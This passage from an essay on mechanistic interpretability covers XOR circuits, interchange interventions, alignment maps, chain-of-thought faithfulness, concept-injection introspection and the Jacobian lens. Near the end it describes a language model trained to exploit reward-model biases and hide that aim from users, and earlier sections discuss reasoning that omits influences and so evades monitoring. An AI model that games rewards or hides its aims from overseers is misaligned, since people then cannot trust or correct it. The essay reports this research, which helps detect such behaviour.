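| Input | Activation with weights 1 and 8 | Output | Activation with weights 4 and 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
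| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In general, we can multiply everything that comes into such a unit by any positive number and divide the outgoing weight by the same number without changing the output. A negative number would not work, because the unit would then block the inputs it used to pass. As with the tank and its gauge, the outputs determine the product of the two coefficients, which is 8, but neither coefficient by itself.

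In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved that if one kind of network with a single hidden layer has no superfluous units, its outputs determine its weights, apart from the order of the units and some changes of sign. Charles Fefferman proved a similar result for many deeper networks in 1994. These theorems resemble Moore's and Kalman's. They assume that we know the network's output for every input, so of the three kinds of ignorance we found with machines, only relabelling remains.

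Anyone with the network's file can see whether the weights are 1 and 8 or 4 and 2. The difference still matters when we interpret the network. An input of 3 produces an activation of 3 in one unit and 12 in the other, although both have the same effect on the output. So we cannot tell how important a unit is from the size of its activation alone.

### Reading the weights and activations

We can read all of a neural network's weights from its file and record every activation while the network runs, but these numbers aren't labelled with what they represent. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find a simpler algorithm that explains how the network gets its results.

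We can see the difficulty in a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output yes when exactly one of them is 1, which logicians call exclusive or. One hidden unit adds the inputs. The other doubles their sum, subtracts 1 and turns any negative result into 0. The output is three times the first unit's value minus twice the second's, and we count anything above one half as yes.

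| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (no) |
| Exactly one is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (yes) |
| Both are 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 (no) |

We might say that the first unit detects whether at least one input is 1, because its activation is then above 0, and that the second detects whether both are 1, because its activation then rises from 1 to 3. The network answers yes when the first condition holds and the second does not. But we could also exchange the two roles, because the first unit's activation rises from 1 to 2 when both inputs are 1, and the second unit's is above 0 when at least one is. Both explanations fit everything the network does when we don't intervene on it.

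We can test the two explanations by changing an activation inside the network. We set both inputs to 0 but overwrite the second unit's activation with 1, the value it has when exactly one input is 1. If the second explanation is right and this unit detects whether at least one input is 1, the network should now answer yes. If the first is right and the unit detects whether both are, the answer should still be no. The output is −2, which means no, so the second explanation is wrong. The first gives the right answer for all nine combinations of the two activations. Researchers call this test an *interchange intervention* because it puts an activation from one run into another.

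#### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the tests researchers use leave only one explanation. They trained a network to compute exclusive or. It had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough to search thoroughly.

In one search, researchers found 85 *circuits*, parts of the network that still give all the right answers when the rest is removed. They then looked for ways of reading each unit in a circuit as a simple logical operation, such as "and" or "or", so that the readings of earlier units always determined those of later ones. They found 45,543 consistent readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

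In the other search, they started with two algorithms for exclusive or and used interchange interventions to look for groups of units that matched the steps of either one. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Interventions of this kind therefore did not settle which algorithm the trained network used, although one had settled the question in our small example, a network of nearly the same size.

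When Méloux and colleagues widened the network's layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. These figures are underestimates because the team could not examine every circuit. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Networks that had to learn several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

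These networks are tiny compared with language models, and the problem might lessen as networks grow, but Méloux and colleagues reply that someone would have to show why it should. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They doubt that preferring simpler explanations would help, since it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation because it needs one more unit.

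#### What the explanations disagree about

Méloux and colleagues relate their result to the philosophical problem of underdetermination, in which the evidence does not decide between rival theories. Their example is the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions but seem to describe different things.

We can also compare the existence of several explanations for one network with Lewis's humility, though the comparison is our own. The physicists in the toy world could not discover by any experiment whether P or Q did the attracting. The network's file, however, contains everything about how the network calculates, and anybody can work out the effect of any intervention. If two explanations predict different effects, we can find out which is wrong, even if both have passed every test so far. If they agree about every possible intervention, they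 describe the same network, and we may use whichever is more convenient. Researchers who have found one good explanation therefore cannot assume it is the only one, but the existence of others does not show that the network has a hidden nature.

Some interpretability researchers reply that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that an intervention may activate a normally dormant pathway and so produce an explanation that misrepresents how the network works. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues answered in 2024 that the explanation still lets us predict and control the network. This is a good defence of the method, but it gives up part of the original claim, because a pathway the network can be made to use may not be the one it used to reach a particular answer.

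### Maps that can match any algorithm

In large networks, a single unit often helps represent several things, so researchers look for the steps of an algorithm in combinations of units. They use an *alignment map*, which translates a layer's activations into a new list of numbers of the same length without losing information. Each step of the algorithm is assigned its own part of the new list. To test the map, researchers translate the activations from two runs, exchange one part, translate back and let the network finish. The score is the proportion of tests in which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give.

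Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we may use any map between the algorithm and the network, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that performs the task. The theorem has further conditions, which they think ordinary networks nearly meet. The most important are that no layer loses information about the input and that each layer, given suitable activations, could produce any possible output.

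Roughly, this is true because of what a very complicated map could do. If every sentence leaves its own pattern of activations in a layer, the map can identify the sentence from the pattern, compute what the algorithm would have calculated by that point, and treat the result as what the layer represents. After an exchange, it can translate back into whatever activations make the network give the required answer. Like Block's machine, the map succeeds because it already contains the answers. The network supplies only distinct patterns and a way to turn them into outputs.

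We think the theorem resembles Newman's objection that a claim about structure alone establishes only how many things there are. Similarly, a match through an unrestricted map establishes little more than that the layer has kept the relevant information and can influence the output.

#### Matching untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer could find such maps in practice. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million weights and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the two names come in the same order the second time, then chooses the other name.

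Another neural network, used as the map, matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models with random weights. It could also match the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, although neither had learned the task. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network performs the task, but they show how much the map can contribute to the match. A perfect score would be no evidence that a model had learned to use the algorithm.

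#### Restoring the content

We can make a match informative again by limiting the map. The strictest limit allows only single units, as in our network with two hidden units. A common compromise allows only *linear* maps, which form weighted sums of the activations. The largest model learned the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The complicated map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, but a linear map improved roughly as the model did and came close to perfect only when training was complete.

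The limit to linear maps has a basis in how networks compute. Each unit begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can readily use anything we can find with a weighted sum. The limit therefore works somewhat like Lewis's restriction to natural properties, because it excludes purely formal matches. But there is good evidence that networks represent some things nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss these. Sutter and colleagues also found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map was still performing some of the computation. They lean towards the linear explanation in this case but admit that they cannot formally justify it.

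We can also test the map on cases that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names to find the map and another to test it, the scores were low. A map that captured how the model keeps track of names should also have worked for new ones. In an earlier debate about reading information from networks, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 to check how well a method could learn arbitrary labels. If it learns them as well as the real ones, its success is little evidence about the network. An explanation can fail any of these checks, but passing them doesn't prove that it is unique.

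### Asking a language model about itself

Language models can also answer questions about how they work. These answers are outputs like any others, and a model may produce them only because it learned from text in which people describe their thoughts. We need other evidence of what happened inside the model to find out whether an answer describes it.

#### Written reasoning

Many models write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines this text as faithful to the extent that its steps correspond to the mechanisms the model actually uses. Because these mechanisms are hard to interpret, researchers usually judge faithfulness from the outputs alone. For example, they may put a hint at a particular answer in the question. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, its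 chain of thought has left out something that influenced the answer. Even without hints, models sometimes give different arguments for the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers.

The test with hints resembles Nisbett and Wilson's experiments but can avoid Smith and Miller's objection to them, because researchers can ask the same model the same question with and without the hint. If they also remove the randomness from its choice of words, they can establish that the hint changed a particular answer, though they do not learn how.

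Researchers have also altered the written reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work on Claude models by Lanham and colleagues, who cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it to see whether the final answer changed. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models often reached the correct answer anyway, which suggests that the answer did not depend on the altered text. But the model reads this text as it continues, so altering it is another way of changing the input. *Dissociation* reports a similar criticism made by Parcalabescu and Frank in 2024, that faithfulness tests can be seen as measuring whether outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside.

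Faithful reasoning may still be incomplete. *Lie to Me* distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, because a model can be hard to monitor if its reasoning seems faithful but leaves out an important factor. Similarly, a person may truthfully say that she chose a flat for its light and not mention that her sister lives next door.

#### Reporting an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) checked a model's self-reports against a pattern he had added to its activations. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. To get a pattern that represents a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations when it was asked to talk about that word and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed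 anything.

Lindsey required a self-report to be true and to depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model may correctly describe itself as a language model because it was trained to say so, without having examined itself. The state must also influence the report by an internal route. If an injected pattern makes a model talk about dust, and the model then infers from its own words that something is affecting it, an outside observer could have drawn the same inference. Lindsey therefore counted a report only if the model said it had noticed an injection before it named the concept.

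With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injected patterns did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes does not explain its reports. Random patterns were less effective, even at greater strength, and the model noticed only 9 in 100 of them. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything but went on to remark that the ocean was calm.

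If we inject a concept in half of 100 trials, we should expect about ten correct reports and few or no false ones. A report is therefore good evidence of an injection, but a denial is poor evidence that there was none, since the model could deny an injection in as many as 40 of the 50 trials that had one. The results also depend on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 out of 50 answers suggested that it was aware of the injected concept.

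In another experiment, Lindsey inserted "bread" as the model's answer where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called it an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" before that point, the model accepted the word as its intended answer. This report depended on an internal state, as he required, but it was wrong about where the word came from, because Lindsey had put it there.

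Lindsey warns that models may invent details in their reports. When a model describes an injected thought as intense or out of place, he can confirm only that a concept was injected and which one it was. He also did not directly show that the model represents its own state rather than responding to it in some simpler way. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar procedure, in which half the trials are controls, and scores detecting an injection separately from naming the concept. This distinction is useful because when Lindsey injected random patterns, the concepts his model named seemed arbitrary, even when it correctly reported a change.

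#### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for the states that a model's reports depend on in ordinary use, when no concept has been injected. They measured how a small change in a layer's activations affects the chance that the model will produce each word in its vocabulary, either next or later in the text, and averaged the effects over a thousand passages. For each word, this gave them an activation pattern that tends to make the model say the word when an occasion arises. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the table of derivatives it uses. They computed the lens from average effects and did not fit it to an algorithm, so it lacks the flexibility that made Sutter and colleagues' maps uninformative.

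In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby".

We should partly expect this, since they built the lens from effects on the model's output. For a more independent test, Gurnee and colleagues represented concepts by Lindsey's method and divided each pattern into a part that the lens could account for and a remainder. The lens's part made up only 6 or 7 per cent of a typical pattern's variance. They then used each part separately, adjusted to the same strength, to replace one concept with another. The new concept moved into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials with the lens's part and in 5 per cent with the remainder. So most of the pattern that represents a concept hardly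 affects the model's reports about it.

The model also uses these patterns in reasoning that does not appear in its output. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model outputs 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for spider with the one for ant, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions that required such an unstated step, similar replacements in Sonnet 4.5 produced the answer matching the new pattern 70 per cent of the time.

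Other processes run without these patterns. When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, the model wrote in Spanish. The model can also break lines at about the right width without any number appearing in the lens, although numbers appear if someone asks how long the lines are. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with the way we consciously plan a shopping trip but adjust our posture without noticing. A model may therefore report accurately on some of its processing and have no access to the rest. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cite earlier work in which a language model's account of how it had done a sum had little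 to do with its actual method.

#### Checking the lens against a known secret

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and to conceal this aim from users. When the model began answering ordinary questions, including what 17 times 23 is, "reward" and "bias" repeatedly appeared among the lens's 25 strongest words. Neither appeared for a comparison model without this training. This is good evidence that an internal measurement can reveal an aim that one ordinary answer does not, but weaker evidence that it can do so when nobody knows the aim, because the researchers knew which words to look for.

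The model's statements may also omit something that the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues found out which of two options Sonnet 4.5 preferred, then started its answer with the other one. The lens showed "BUT" much more strongly than when they started with the preferred option, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the option they had given it. We should be careful about calling this a silent objection, because the lens shows only that the model was ready to say "but", and that word can introduce other things.

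Another limit is that the lens has patterns only for single words or fragments, so it can miss a concept that takes a phrase to express. It also does not show how concepts fit together, and some of its results make no sense to the researchers. Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's own models, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, but according to the introduction to the commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated some of the findings on a model with publicly available weights.

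The work's title refers to global workspace theory, which Dehaene and colleagues helped to develop. They hold that for information to be conscious is simply for it to enter the workspace. They find many similarities between the brain's workspace and the model's, but note that the model largely lacks self-sustained activity, which depends on feedback in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. A defender of recurrent processing theory could accept all their measurements and still deny that the model has experiences, because signals pass through the layers in only one direction within each step. More measurements of the same kind would not settle this disagreement, since both sides can already agree about what the network does.
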